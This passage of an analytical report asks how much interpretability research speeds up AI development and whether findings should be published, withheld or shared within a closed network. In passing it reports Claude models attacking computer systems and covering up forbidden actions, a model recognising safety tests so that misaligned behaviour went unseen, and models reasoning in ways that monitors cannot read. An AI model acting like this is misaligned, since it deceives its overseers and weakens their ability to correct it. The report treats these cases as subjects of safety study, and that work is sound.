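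Gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure, already tunes every circuit at once. For a model with 8 billion weights, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, using about as much compute as running the model two more times. Trying the weights one by one would take 8 billion runs. Training repeats the calculation after every step, so each change takes the earlier ones into account. If a small adjustment to some circuit would help, more training will usually find it, even if nobody knows what the circuit does.

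Gradient descent can't set its own objective, detect faulty training examples or add a missing component. An agent that understands part of a model could help with all of these, as in the sycophancy experiment, where steering improved the target and gradient descent changed the weights. This seems a much more likely route to faster progress than tuning circuits by hand. The original worry would be more convincing if an agent used an explanation to find an edit that beat fine-tuning with the same compute, but none of the agents described here has done so.

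### Rewriting a network as code

In an older proposal, an AI would completely reverse-engineer the network, replace it with ordinary code that implements the same algorithm, and then improve the code. Progress might then be very fast, because agents are already good at improving programs when software can check the result, as AlphaEvolve showed.

Researchers can also convert simple programs into networks. For Khan and colleagues' benchmark, a compiler turned each program into a small transformer, and further training made the weights look more natural. The transformers' circuits have two components on average. Converting networks into code has worked on a similar scale, for instance with clock arithmetic.

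A language model differs from a small network in more than size, because much of what it has learned is facts and associations that no short algorithm could generate. Code that reproduced them would need an enormous table of numbers, which would be no easier to edit than the weights. Translating a model into editable code is more plausible for the parts that compute something compact, such as addition, but an agent that needs to add can already write a line of code to do it.

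## How much interpretability could speed up AI research

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI assistance explains most of the difference. This is the best public estimate of how fast AI research is accelerating, so it is a reference point for judging how much interpretability could add.

### The measured pace

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

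The main public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. All of these numbers concern tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain how they relate to messier work.

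In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

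It is less clear whether progress became steadily faster or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone would fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Scores from unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well.

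METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. If the pace has risen by 90%, AI assistance would account for about 70 percentage points and everything else for about 20. Interpretability done by people would be one part of those 20 points, along with better data, new staff and all other ideas. The 20 points would leave out any gain from interpretability that improved the AI assistants, because METR would attribute it to AI. They would also leave out a steady contribution that began before October 2025, because it wouldn't add to the acceleration.

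Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't mention interpretability among the causes. METR published no figures for the separate stages of model training, so outsiders can't calculate interpretability's share. The public evidence is compatible with either no contribution or a modest one.

An earlier acceleration has a better-documented cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. These models brought a one-off jump in capabilities and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers produce them mainly through reinforcement learning, which doesn't require understanding what happens inside them.

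### Illustration: speeding up part of the work

Suppose interpretability makes some share *f* of research work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The total speed becomes:

speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If a tenth of the work goes three times as fast, the work as a whole goes 1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.033) = 1.07 times as fast, a gain of 7%. Both inputs are invented, since nobody has measured them. The table shows how the gain depends on them.

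| Share of work affected | Gain if that work goes 3 times as fast | Gain if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 7% | 11% |
| 30% | 25% | 43% |
| 75% | 100% | 300% |

Interpretability would have to triple the speed of three quarters of all research work to double the pace of AI research by itself. None of the cases in this report comes close to that.

The share can grow, however. If agents made the other 90% of the work ten times faster, the remaining tenth would take up more than half of the total time, and tripling its speed would raise the overall pace by 54% instead of 7%. Interpretability would therefore matter much more if it helped with work that agents can't yet speed up, such as judging whether a design will still work in a very large model.

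Progress also doesn't speed up as much as researchers do, because they need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, using the fact that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, all his models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

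Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate instead. She also works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
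2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays the same, the pace rises only with the square root of labour. Labour must then increase 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase grows over time. It may now be around 10-fold.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which is close, although people are poor judges of their own productivity.

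By the same reasoning, if the 7% gain above applies only to researchers' labour, algorithms would improve 3.4% faster (√1.07 ≈ 1.034). On Cotra's assumptions, algorithms account for half to two thirds of capability growth, so capabilities would grow only about 2% faster overall.

### Illustration: a single compute saving

Interpretability can also contribute a finding that cuts the compute needed for a given result. Suppose algorithmic progress makes training three times as efficient every year, and one finding saves 10% of the compute. Its value in time is the number of years *t* for which ordinary progress would bring the same saving:

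3*ᵗ* = 1 ÷ 0.9, so *t* = ln(1.11) ÷ ln(3) = 0.096 years

That is about five weeks. A 20% saving, like Hyena's at small scale, would be worth about ten weeks, and halving the compute would be worth seven and a half months.

Such a finding saves less time when the field is moving faster. If efficiency rose ninefold a year, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the 10% saving would equal only two and a half weeks of progress. This also assumes that the saving applies to the whole training run. A method that cuts the computation in the attention layers by 10% saves much less than 10% overall if most of the computation is elsewhere, and a smaller cache for long conversations saves nothing in training.

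### When gains feed back into research

A better model can do more research, which can lead to further improvements. The illustrations leave out this feedback loop, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed in 2025 for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their main parameter is the return to research, *r*. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times.

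Consider the extreme case in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers. To double efficiency once, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so the amount of new research needed also grows by that factor from one doubling to the next. The workforce doubles in the same period. Each doubling therefore takes

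2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates until it approaches some limit. If *r* is below 1, they get longer and progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the work.

The table assumes that the first doubling normally takes a year. In the second row, interpretability has just produced a one-off 10% efficiency gain, so there are 10% more AI researchers from then on.

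| | First doubling | Fifth doubling | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.8 | 12 months | 24 months | 87 months |
| *r* = 0.8, after a one-off gain of 10% | 11 months | 22 months | 79 months |
| *r* = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| *r* = 1.2 | 12 months | 8 months | 48 months |

The one-off gain shortens every doubling by 9%, but each doubling still takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 1.2 leaves the first doubling unchanged but makes each later one shorter than the one before, instead of longer.

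A one-off gain can still grow through the loop. When *r* is below 1, the gain eventually grows to 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times its original size on a logarithmic scale. With *r* = 0.5 it doubles, as in the earlier example where each improvement led to another half its size. With *r* = 0.8, a 10% improvement would eventually leave software 61% ahead of where it would otherwise have been (1.1⁵ = 1.61). This assumes nobody would otherwise have found the improvement later.

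Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up from August 2025, separates the initial speed-up when AI takes over research from the returns afterwards. Most of the interpretability results in earlier sections are one-off gains. An attention gate improves every model that includes it, but it doesn't make the next improvement easier to find. To raise *r*, interpretability would have to keep making later discoveries easier even as the simple ideas run out. The recall tests that grew out of induction heads come closest, because designers have reused them for several generations of layers. But Arora and colleagues had to replace the first versions within a year because they no longer revealed what was wrong.

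Nobody has measured *r* well. Eth and Davidson think the available evidence suggests it could be above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts, some of whom expect the loop to stop because new algorithms become harder to find. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. This is some evidence against an early slowdown, but it isn't enough to determine *r*, because people still did part of the research and Anthropic's computing power was also growing.

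### Compute as a bottleneck

The loop could also stall because AI researchers multiply faster than the chips they need for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this objection with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on compute *K* and labour *L*, it is:

pace = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs start at 1, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square-root rule that Cotra uses. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits how much the other can add. The table gives the pace when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

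| Labour | ρ close to 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2 |

The dispute is largely about which column is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two versions of a formula of this kind to data from four leading laboratories. In the basic version, labour could easily replace compute. In the other, which accounted for how large frontier experiments have become, a shortage of either input limited the gains from the other. The data can't settle the dispute because they cover so few laboratories and the two versions give such different results.

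People who doubt the bottleneck reply that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, and that more efficient software gets more out of the same chips. METR's assessment offers them some support, since it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But the assessment covers a much smaller increase in labour than the hundredfold one in the table, and the ρ = −0.2 and square-root columns hardly differ until labour has grown more than tenfold.

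The compute bottleneck makes some interpretability findings more valuable. If ρ = −0.2 and a laboratory already has 100 times as much labour, doubling its labour again raises the pace of research by 21%, whereas doubling its compute raises it by 63%. A finding that lets researchers run the same experiments on half the compute has the same effect as doubling compute. So if agents make research labour plentiful, interpretability is likely to contribute more by saving compute than by saving labour. Small tests that predict how a design will perform at full size would be especially useful, if they are accurate. Existing tests are least reliable when comparing different families of design, which is where they would help a search most.

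### The cases so far

Past cases are a better guide to the size of the effect than invented inputs. The table applies the three tests from the first section to the main cases.

| Case | Did the finding guide the design? | Did it spread? | Would it have come soon anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller image filters | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| H3 | Yes | Only the short convolution | Very probably |
| Mamba and delta-rule layers | A little | Yes | Very probably |
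| StreamingLLM | Yes | Yes, in standard software | Yes |
| Learned attention sink | Yes | Yes, in some open-weight models | Probably |
| Attention gate | Partly | Yes, in some open-weight models | Probably |
| LLM.int8() | Yes | Yes, in standard software | Probably |
| DuoAttention | Yes, but the method finds the heads by training | No public evidence | Less likely |

The image filters, StreamingLLM, the learned sink and LLM.int8() pass the first two tests, but none clearly passes the third. The case that interpretability was needed is strongest for DuoAttention, but nobody outside the leading companies knows whether they use it. The table omits fact editing and the experiments with research agents because no lasting capability gain in a leading model is publicly known to have come from them.

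A gain that would have come anyway produces only a temporary lead. Suppose interpretability supplies one finding a year, each finding saves 10% of compute, and each would otherwise have arrived a year later. The field is then always one finding ahead, which is worth about five weeks at the threefold rate of progress used above. The lead doesn't grow, so after the first year the field moves no faster than it would have without interpretability.

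Some real findings gave more than this example assumes, and others gave less. LLM.int8() nearly halved the memory needed to run large models, but not to train them. StreamingLLM arrived after a similar method, so its lead was about zero. Closed laboratories may have made better use of findings about model internals than outsiders can tell. Still, interpretability would have to supply much bigger gains, or gains that nobody could find by experiment, to turn a few weeks' lead into a large acceleration.

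### How near full understanding is

Interpretability's effect on the speed of AI research may be small so far only because the explanations are poor. A complete account of how a model reasons could help far more than the fragments researchers have now. If so, the past decade would be a poor basis for predicting the next one.

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from seeking such an account. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a change from complete reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring success on concrete tasks. The team was disappointed with the progress of the ambitious approach, both its own and other people's, and described near-complete reverse engineering as "far out of reach". It gave several reasons:

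- Sparse autoencoders leave a significant reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing.
- When researchers remove a component, other parts of the model compensate, so experiments don't give clean answers.
- Newer models reason at length, use tools and act over many turns, which makes the process to be explained far more complicated.
- Models designed to be interpretable from the start still seem too expensive to build at the frontier.

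The team had also tested whether better explanations lead to better tools. It expected a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder's features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The podcast host Robert Wiblin introduces an interview with Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, by saying that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out the ambitious approach succeeding with more time and investment, and it doesn't want everyone to stop trying.

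Anthropic changed direction for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had long been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components. The team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey stresses that safety work urgently needs interpretability to find out why Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

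Anthropic's decision to move its effort elsewhere is weaker evidence than Google DeepMind's, because urgency alone could explain it. But if the team had expected a full account of a model within a year or so, it would have had a strong reason to finish that work. Anthropic also moved its effort despite having the research agents of 2026, which might have revived the ambitious programme. Those agents did not exist when Google DeepMind made its judgement.

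Neither team was trying to make models more capable, and an engineer doesn't need a full explanation to improve a design. The larger obstacle for engineering may be the "bitter lesson" that adding computing power tends to work better than building in structure by hand. The cases in the table fit this lesson fairly well. The learned sink adds one number per head, and the gate adds a simple multiplication. Both remove a constraint, and the model learns during training how to use the change. Designs that copied more of a discovered mechanism, such as H3, didn't last as well. If this pattern holds, interpretability will mostly find faults in architectures, and the number of large faults remaining may be limited.

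Some people in AI safety expect interpretability to become useful for safety and capability at the same time. An explanation reliable enough to show that a model isn't deceiving anyone would have to cover much of how the model plans and reasons, and a developer could also use it to see why the model's plans fail. This makes it hard to believe both that interpretability will one day guarantee safety and that it will never do much for capability.

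This argument is persuasive for complete explanations but much less so for partial ones. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had only a very incomplete idea of what the model was doing. The result was valuable for safety, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone build a stronger model.

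Some other safety work also helps AI research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced a model's unwanted switches between languages to badly translated training data, a fault any developer would want to fix. The Anthropic team now makes finding the cause of bad behaviour one of its priorities, and the same skills would help to find the cause of mistakes in mathematics. Progress in diagnosis is therefore likely to benefit both safety and AI research. Progress in monitoring is likely to benefit them less equally, because a developer who is monitoring a model only needs to know that something is wrong.

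### Faster delegation through better assurance

Interpretability could also speed up AI research without improving any model, by letting developers trust the models they have. A developer who can't tell whether an agent's work is sound has to spend time checking it.

Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours. If an agent does it in one hour and the researcher then spends three hours reviewing the result, the task takes four hours, which is 2.5 times as fast. If a reliable monitor cuts the review to one hour, the task takes two hours, which is five times as fast. The researcher can also supervise three times as many agents, because each task takes one hour of their time instead of three. Without the monitor, making the agent ten times faster would only cut the total from four hours to 3.1, because the review would still take three hours.

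This route could have a larger effect than better architectures, since it applies to all the work that agents do under supervision. But people at OpenAI still step in on many of the agents' longer tasks, partly because they don't trust the agents and partly to correct real mistakes, which a monitor can find but not fix.

Developers monitor their agents mainly by reading what the agents write, including their reasoning. Lindsey warns that this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read activations might compensate for this. If so, interpretability would first help developers keep delegating as much work to agents as they do now, before it allowed them to delegate more.

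Agents that repair faults could have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues want to automate alignment research so that it can keep pace with AI that helps to build AI. If safety work would otherwise delay the next model, doing that work faster gets the model finished sooner, even if it doesn't make the model more capable.

Better assurance can also slow AI research down. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced a perfect test result with a worrying one, and a careful developer would delegate less after such a discovery. A monitor that misses problems is worse, because the developer then gives agents work they aren't fit to do.

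There is no public evidence yet that a developer has delegated more research because of an interpretability result. In August, OpenAI's agents were already working far more hours than its researchers, even though monitoring was imperfect, so a lack of assurance can't have limited delegation very much. In the most important parts of model training, the limit seems to be ability. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions there without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Once agents can do that work, it will be much harder for people to check, and a developer will have to decide whether to let a model make choices about its successor's training that nobody can fully review.

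## Arguments for publishing and for withholding findings

In April 2023, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan started a debate on an online forum about how widely to share mechanistic interpretability research. They worried that engineers would use the findings to make AI more capable before safety researchers could use them to make it safer. They recommended differential publishing, in which researchers compare a finding's likely value for safety with its likely value for capability and choose an audience accordingly. The smallest audience is a trusted circle that reads a private document. A safety forum post, a public preprint and a conference paper each reach more people.

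Hobbhahn and Chan also asked other people in the field for their opinions.

| Participant | View in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Be cautious by default. Show foundational findings to a small circle first, and publish low-risk ones widely |
| Richard (who gave only his first name) | Publish almost everything |
| Neel Nanda | Publish most work, and think harder about which projects to start |
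| Stephen Casper | If work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Findings so far are too shallow to be dangerous, but prepare now to keep deeper ones private |
| Nate Soares | Share findings freely inside a closed community and keep them from everyone else |

Several of them thought interpretability had so far done little for either capability or safety. They disagreed mainly about what would happen if interpretability methods became much better.

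### More people work on capability

Far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that most readers of a widely shared paper will be looking for ways to improve models. Capability is also easier to improve than safety because it is easy to measure, so capabilities engineers may well be the first to use a shared insight. In the same discussion, James Payor admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably done harm, because it inspired the Hyena architecture.

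Supporters of openness drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability researchers have 10,000 promising ideas and interpretability researchers have 100. One more idea gives capability researchers 0.01% more to work with and interpretability researchers 1% more. An engineer who already knows several ways to reduce the compute attention needs gains little from another. Payor's example supports this reply, since no leading language model uses Hyena.

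So it matters whether capability researchers could easily replace the finding with an idea of their own, and until now they usually could. But one participant's claim that this kind of research had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" was too strong, because the work on attention sinks that Potts cites has since changed production models.

Ordinary ideas may also become a worse substitute for interpretability findings. A commenter on Soares's post on the subject reported an argument that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so developers will look for insights elsewhere, and interpretability is an obvious place. Research agents have since made small experiments much easier to run, but the argument still applies to questions that require experiments on very large models, which remain expensive.

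### Does deep understanding serve both goals?

Bushnaq thought that making AI safe would probably require researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in C, rather than training it, and have it perform about as well as GPT-2. He expected that understanding to bring massive capability improvements too. People had found current architectures mostly by guesswork, so he saw little reason to think they were near the limit of what the hardware and data allow. Someone else in the discussion compared such understanding to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into one part for reactors and another for bombs.

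*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) likewise warns that interpretability good enough to improve safety could also improve capabilities.

Casper pointed out that in most existing examples, making a model more interpretable makes it less capable. Training a model with very few active connections can make it more readable, but by one estimate, useful levels of this sparsity need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. A researcher who had trained such models thought the gap could shrink a lot, but doubted that even a full explanation of a GPT model would make training much more efficient. The researcher thought the same effort spent on ordinary capability research would save far more compute. Their reason was that explaining how a model generalises and making it efficient require different levels of detail.

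Safety may also require a less complete understanding of models than Bushnaq supposed. According to Wiblin's summary of his interview with Nanda, identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as developers combine it with other techniques. Researchers today are deciding whether to publish findings that give this kind of partial understanding, rather than the complete understanding Bushnaq had in mind.

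### A few findings carry most of the risk

Most papers change nothing, and a few change the whole field. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that five harmless minor publications are no evidence that a major one will be harmless too. Their example was a breakthrough in understanding superposition, the technical name for the way models store more features than they have neurons. They imagined that it might cut the compute a transformer needs by a factor of ten. If efficiency triples every year, as in the previous section's example, that would be worth 25 months of ordinary progress:

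ln(10) ÷ ln(3) = 2.1 years

A good track record gives only limited reassurance about such rare events. Suppose researchers had published 100 comparable findings and none had produced a gain of this size. If each finding had a 3% chance of producing one, that record would still occur about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Publication is also irreversible once people have copied a paper, whereas researchers can release a withheld paper later. This is a good reason to pause before publishing, but a weaker reason to withhold a finding for long, because safety researchers go without it in the meantime. Hobbhahn and Chan also noted that the benefits, like the harms, are concentrated in a few findings. A breakthrough on superposition, for example, could greatly improve researchers' ability to read models.

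Selective publication works only if researchers can recognise dangerous findings in advance. Hobbhahn and Chan considered foundational insights the riskiest, detection methods such as probes less risky, and findings about one more circuit hardly risky at all. Mckernon and Shovelain added that studying an AI's values is safer than studying its plans, since a developer could use knowledge of its plans to improve its planning.

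Applied to past findings, these guidelines give mixed results. They would have flagged induction heads, though that finding probably saved architecture designers only a few months. They would have classed probes as fairly safe, but Goodfire later used them as a reward in training. Massive activations would have been hard to classify, since they looked like a curiosity until engineers connected them with rounding errors and attention sinks.

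### Soares's closed network

Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) proposes a network of people from many organisations who study modern AI systems, share everything with one another and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. Soares did not want to make the field private immediately, because he guessed that it was not yet near any insight that would significantly improve capabilities and thought that privacy would hinder its growth. But he expected a successful field to find serious capability improvements before it had learned enough to make AI safe, and he thought it would need to work in private by then. He also considered it much more important to stop people publishing direct capability research.

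Such a network would keep some of the benefits of publication, because members could check and extend one another's work. Bushnaq wanted researchers to set up the arrangements early, with non-disclosure agreements that might rest only on honour. Others suggested central lists of trusted people and a forum off the public internet, but conceded that this would make research less efficient. When someone asked how to keep results in a "local cluster" larger than one organisation, Payor replied that, without better ideas, it mostly meant keeping them within a single research group.

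Leaks would be hard to prevent. If each member of a 50-person network has a 1% chance per year of passing a finding to an AI developer, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The 1% is invented, but researchers do change jobs, and those who join AI companies take what they know with them. Mckernon and Shovelain compare closed sharing to keeping smallpox samples in secure laboratories, though they admit that the analogy is imperfect. An idea is harder to contain than a smallpox sample because a person can pass it on in a sentence.

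The network would also have to decide whether to admit people from AI companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ some of the best-known interpretability teams, so the network would lose much expertise by excluding them, but admitting them would mean trusting that what a team learns never influences its colleagues' designs. One participant in the debate suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to produce insights useful for capability, while another thought such teams were mostly free to choose their own research.

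### What researchers lose by keeping findings private

Outside scrutiny has corrected several important mistakes in this field. Meng and colleagues published their work on causal tracing and OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, so other groups could show that causal tracing hardly helps in choosing where to edit a model and that the descriptions are often wrong. A trusted circle can also find mistakes, but it has fewer people, who are more likely to share the same assumptions. Uncorrected mistakes are especially dangerous in safety work, where a developer might rely on a monitor that doesn't detect what it should.

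One reply to Soares argued that he treated interpretability too much as a search for a single big insight. It is also a set of tools, which become good when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if it meant that everyone could easily look inside their models and did so. This is a reasonable trade if the tools bring more than six months of safety progress, but nobody knows whether they would. Another commenter pointed out that an interpretability tool can serve as a general debugger for models, so developers would use it for more than safety.

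Openness also helps recruitment, because a field that publishes at conferences attracts academics, who need publications for their careers. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne wrote that colleagues could be drawn from capability work into interpretability because it is interesting or prestigious. The mathematician expected that they would tend to choose projects that also help capability, but still considered this better than their current work.

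Recruits can also leave safety research for other work. A follow-up note to *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) mentions readers' observation that interpretability trains people for ordinary machine-learning jobs. The net effect on the number of safety researchers is therefore uncertain, although a field whose work nobody can see will struggle to recruit.

Independent evaluators also need published methods to check what developers say about their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends research agreements under which AI companies, interpretability organisations and federal agencies would jointly look for weaknesses in AI systems. It also suggests that requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing could help, though it may not be enough. Auditors need access to the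 model as well as the methods. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that Hobbhahn now runs, argues that evaluators embedded in AI companies need persistent, deep access.

Finally, secrecy among outside researchers doesn't stop companies from making the same discoveries. A company can use its own team's findings without publishing them, and it has the computing power to apply them to the largest models. If universities and nonprofits also withhold their findings, companies miss some ideas, while everyone else loses access to most of the field's research. Soares would answer that companies shouldn't do this work openly either. Secrecy would keep their findings from rivals, but only a binding promise would prevent each company from using its own.

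### Choosing the project first

Nanda thought the debate should focus less on whether to publish and more on which projects to choose. If publishing a result would do net harm, he argued, the researcher should probably have chosen a project with a clearer benefit for safety. He wanted a large, thriving field that valued a rigorous understanding of models, and he feared one in which people gained status by making models better. He accepted that researchers should consider direct effects on capabilities, like that of induction heads, before publishing. But he thought indirect effects were too hard to predict and that worrying about them would paralyse people. He had often seen beginners worry about advancing capabilities, although a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do so.

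Casper's position was similar but more cautious. He wrote that when people do take on risky projects, they should have no financial stake in the results. He allowed for exceptions, such as helping a more careful developer stay competitive.

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* suggests that researchers ask who will cite their work, rather than whether they can imagine a good use for it. The post argues that companies have commercial reasons to steer idealistic people towards safety work that also improves products. Asking who will cite the work is useful at the start of a project, when changing direction is still easy.

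Choosing projects carefully can't replace a publication policy, because the most important results are often unexpected. A researcher who sets out to detect deception may discover a more efficient way to train models. For this reason, a participant in the later discussion of H3 recommended narrow projects on models' values, whose results, if used at all, would probably be used for safety. The reply was that broad exploration can reveal problems nobody knew to look for. Both points are fair, and they suggest that exploratory projects need a publication decision more than narrow ones do.

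### Have the participants changed their minds?

None of the main participants seems to have reversed their position, but some have modified it. Hobbhahn has turned his cautious default into a rule. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to lower it has to justify doing so. The rule covers all of Apollo's research, much of which concerns models' behaviour, not their internals. Chan kept to the original position in his later reply about H3, but added that it wasn't necessarily right to publish everything.

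Soares now wants much more than a voluntary network. His 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI and argues that publishing research into more efficient AI should be illegal.

Bushnaq, Nanda and Casper co-wrote the public research agenda with Sharkey and others. Bushnaq is also first author on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and Goodfire posted a summary of it in May 2026. His continued publishing doesn't show that he has become less worried, because in 2023 he had no objection to publishing weak methods, and he may still consider today's methods weak.

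Nanda's views on research have changed more than his views on publishing. In 2023 he judged interpretability by how much it taught him about models. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained his team's turn away from complete reverse engineering, and Google DeepMind publicly invited other researchers to follow. He still puts the choice of project first, but he now wants a quantitative measure of whether the work is succeeding.

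Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from February 2026, goes further. The company wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example, and it welcomes how easy the results are to measure and improve. This comes close to what Nanda feared in 2023, although Goodfire aims to make training safer and says it is not trying to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. But a method that let developers choose what a model learns could also make training for any skill more efficient, and Goodfire expects the method to need less data.

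### What AI agents change

In 2023 an obscure forum post was fairly private because few engineers had time to look for it. An agent can search the entire literature before it starts work. One of Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, drew on published interpretability research when choosing which layers to train. An agent can find a forum post almost as easily as a conference paper, so the intermediate steps of differential publishing now offer much less protection, and whether a finding is public at all matters most.

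Agents may also make better use of some findings than others. They make the fastest progress when software can score each attempt, which is easy for speed and loss but not for many safety properties. The agents did well, though, on faults for which people had written good tests.

Hobbhahn and Chan also foresaw that future models might read about the methods people use to test them, and that no filter on what the models read would be completely reliable. Developers might also train against a published detector until their models pass it without being any safer. Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability methods in training and keeping a different, more resource-intensive set for the final test, but acknowledges that all such solutions are hypothetical. Researchers can make a similar compromise in publishing by explaining how a detector works but keeping the test cases private.

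AI research agents make secrecy less effective because they can rediscover what someone else has withheld. An AI model has already proposed something close to the published work on retrieval heads. To use invented rates, suppose five groups each have a 2% chance per month of making a discovery. Someone will then make it after about ten months on average (1 ÷ 0.10). If agents raise each group's chance to 10% a month, the average wait falls to about two months. As agents improve, withholding a finding may therefore delay others by less each year.

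The companies with the most AI agents are also the most likely to rediscover a withheld result, and they don't have to tell anyone when they do. Secrecy could therefore keep the finding from safety researchers but not from the companies it was meant to stop. This is a strong argument for publishing anything an agent could find by routine search. It is weaker for results that depend on an unusual idea, because models are still worst at choosing what to work on.

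Agents also make a closed network harder to run. If its members use commercial agents, their unpublished notes and code pass through the servers of AI developers. They could instead run an open-weight model on their own machines, but it would be somewhat weaker.

### A decision rule

Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody can stop AI progress, but people can change the order in which things are built. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in that conclusion, but the order matters even to people who think progress could be stopped. Safety researchers' margin is the time until dangerous systems arrive minus the time needed to prepare for them. If publishing a finding shortens the preparation by *S* months and brings dangerous systems *C* months closer, the margin changes by *S* − *C* months.

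Part of both effects would have happened anyway. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* notes that some work that looks like a capability advance may actually lead to less progress than what would have happened without it. A simple rule that allows for independent discovery is to publish if

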